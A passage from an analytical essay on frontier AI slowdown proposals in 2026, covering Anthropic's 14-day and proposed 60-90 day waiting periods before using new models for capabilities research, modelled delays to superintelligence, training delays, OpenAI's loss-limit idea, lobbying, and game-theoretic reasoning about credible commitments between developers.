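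This objection is sound, but it comes from an interested party. A limit on loss would first constrain the company that is best at pretraining, while a company that relies more on reinforcement learning would have more room to continue. Outsiders can't easily tell who that would favour. OpenAI's figures measure how well its models predict the company's own code, which competitors don't have, so developers would need a common test before they could set a common limit.

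Kaplan and Pachocki agree on much. Kaplan wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, "given our uncertainties about alignment", and treats the problems with loss as ones a complete system of limits would have to address. He also disclosed Anthropic's curve, which he could have kept secret if he had wanted to defeat the idea.

### The waiting period

Amodei's second essay is more specific than OpenAI's proposal. He outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit might require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it in research on the next one.

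Anthropic will try a shorter version by itself. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). It may use the model for other work during that time. Anthropic calls this an experiment, and Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait over time.

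The 14-day wait sets research back by much less than 14 days, because the company's researchers still have the previous model. Suppose the new model would let them work 20 percent faster. In 14 days with the old model, they do what would have taken 11.7 days with the new one, so they lose 2.3 days. If the new model would double their speed, they lose seven days. The rule therefore slows research more as AI takes over more of the work, as a speed limit on self-improvement should, but it slows research very little now.

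In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the idea in a model of AI takeoff built by the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Both delays are longer than a single wait because developers go through several generations of models on the way. Nobody has observed the events being modeled, so the exact numbers don't deserve much trust. But a few doubtful assumptions can't explain the gap between four months and the "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. If he still wants a year or two, most of that delay will have to come from the fifth element of his law.

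Häggström is blunter about the September plan, which he had compared to driving through fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the second essay, he thought he should have said 85 instead of 50. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and the dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would delay research by at most 84 days.

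The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, takes the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. That is probably right, but a developer that sincerely wanted a slowdown and didn't trust its rivals would also accept a longer wait under a law that bound everyone than it would take on alone. A company seeking only profit would have little reason to start the experiment, except to get good publicity for a wait of only two weeks.

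### A delay that costs more

Anthropic had already begun to make the bigger sacrifice in the second essay by putting off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security work by then. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident prompted the decision. The delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

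*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it. The loss would be smaller if the researchers use the time to prepare a better training run, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how much they will get done. Still, this is the clearest case so far of a leading developer choosing to slow down without a scare forcing it to.

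Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause costs Anthropic sales but does less to slow frontier development, because a company can keep using an unreleased model for its own research. Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one model, which is more relevant to a slowdown. None of these steps is binding, and Anthropic has dropped a safety commitment before, when its competitors would not match it.

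### Law and money behind the offers

| Offer | Does it bind? | Cost to the proposer so far | Law or money behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators (12 September) | By its own promise | Some secrecy and embarrassment | Asks governments to require them everywhere |
| White House accord (29 September) | No | Almost none | No penalties in law |
| OpenAI's limits (30 November) | No | None from the proposal itself | No bill, enforcer or funding named |
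| Anthropic's 14-day wait (30 November) | By its own promise, as an experiment | A few days of research per model | Outlines a law with a longer wait |
| Anthropic's training delay (30 November) | Already under way | At least six weeks | None needed |
| Loss figures from OpenAI and Anthropic (November and December) | No | Information useful to rivals | None |

Anthropic has the better record of asking for legislation. In June Amodei was already asking for mandatory testing, and said that any preemption should be "surgical". The draft leaked in October did not meet that standard. But he backs three specific export-control measures that would slow down China (Mowshowitz lists them as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security), and offers only "an early outline" for the law that would slow down Anthropic.

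Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. He was asking governments to act, but in very general terms, and the November post is no more specific about what they should do.

The political money mostly predates the proposals. Frontier developers' lobbying spending reached a record in the third quarter, but the September essay came out less than three weeks before the quarter ended. The reports for October to December, due in January, will be the first to cover a full quarter since the call for a slowdown. Anthropic made both its donations to Public First Action before September. In June, Amodei promised money to support the company's proposals on testing and job losses, but he has not made a similar promise for pacing.

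Meanwhile the election groups carried on much as before. Leading the Future kept spending until the November elections and had money left afterwards. Brockman had dropped his second gift to it by 1 October, but not because he now favoured stricter rules. Two months later he signed a proposal for limits on superintelligence. He may see no conflict, since someone can want a few strict limits on superintelligence and light regulation of everything else. But legislators who fear the group will be less willing to write those limits into law. Brockman could reduce that fear by saying publicly that he doesn't want his money used against them.

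### Publicity, or the start of an agreement

Sceptics can easily explain the autumn's essays as self-interested, since a company in the lead would like everyone to slow down, and one about to sell shares would like to look both powerful and responsible. The timing of the September essay fits this explanation, because Anthropic was then preparing its offering and, as Karpf notes, telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

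The November essay fits less well. It came out less than two weeks after the shares began trading, when Anthropic had already collected its money, and it told new shareholders that the next model would be late. The shares were up about 8 percent early that day, at $98.85, after dipping below the offer price of $83 the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors expected the delay to cost them much.

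Amodei says Anthropic starts a "Race to the Top", in which good practices spread because they help a company recruit. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in it. Evaluators or waiting periods could spread the same way, without any agreement between competitors. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence by racing towards it itself, and he doesn't think the safety practices at the "top" are good enough to make up for that.

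The best reply to the charge that a conditional public offer to slow down is just publicity is that an agreement has to start with somebody saying publicly that they would join one. Antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to negotiate limits in private, and a developer that keeps its willingness secret gives its rivals no reason to slow down. The offer is publicity, and it is aimed partly at those rivals.

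An essay supporting a slowdown should persuade rival developers more when the company behind it also delays a model. In the assurance game described earlier, a developer should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than two thirds likely to do the same. Suppose its initial estimate is 50 percent. A rival that would really slow down publishes an essay saying so 90 percent of the time, and one that wouldn't does it 60 percent of the time, because the essay makes it look good. Reading the essay raises the estimate to 60 percent, which isn't enough. If the rival also delays its next model by six weeks, which a sincere rival would do 50 percent of the time and an insincere one 20 percent, the estimate rises to 79 percent and slowing down becomes the better choice. The percentages are invented, but the same reasoning explains why Anthropic's delay should count for more with OpenAI than either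 of Amodei's essays.

OpenAI and Anthropic have completed one exchange of this sort. OpenAI published its loss figures, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked it on X for sharing more than Anthropic had. Within two weeks, Kaplan published Anthropic's curve "in kind". Each company gave a competitor useful information without a contract or law requiring it. OpenAI has not yet responded to the six-week delay with a delay of its own.
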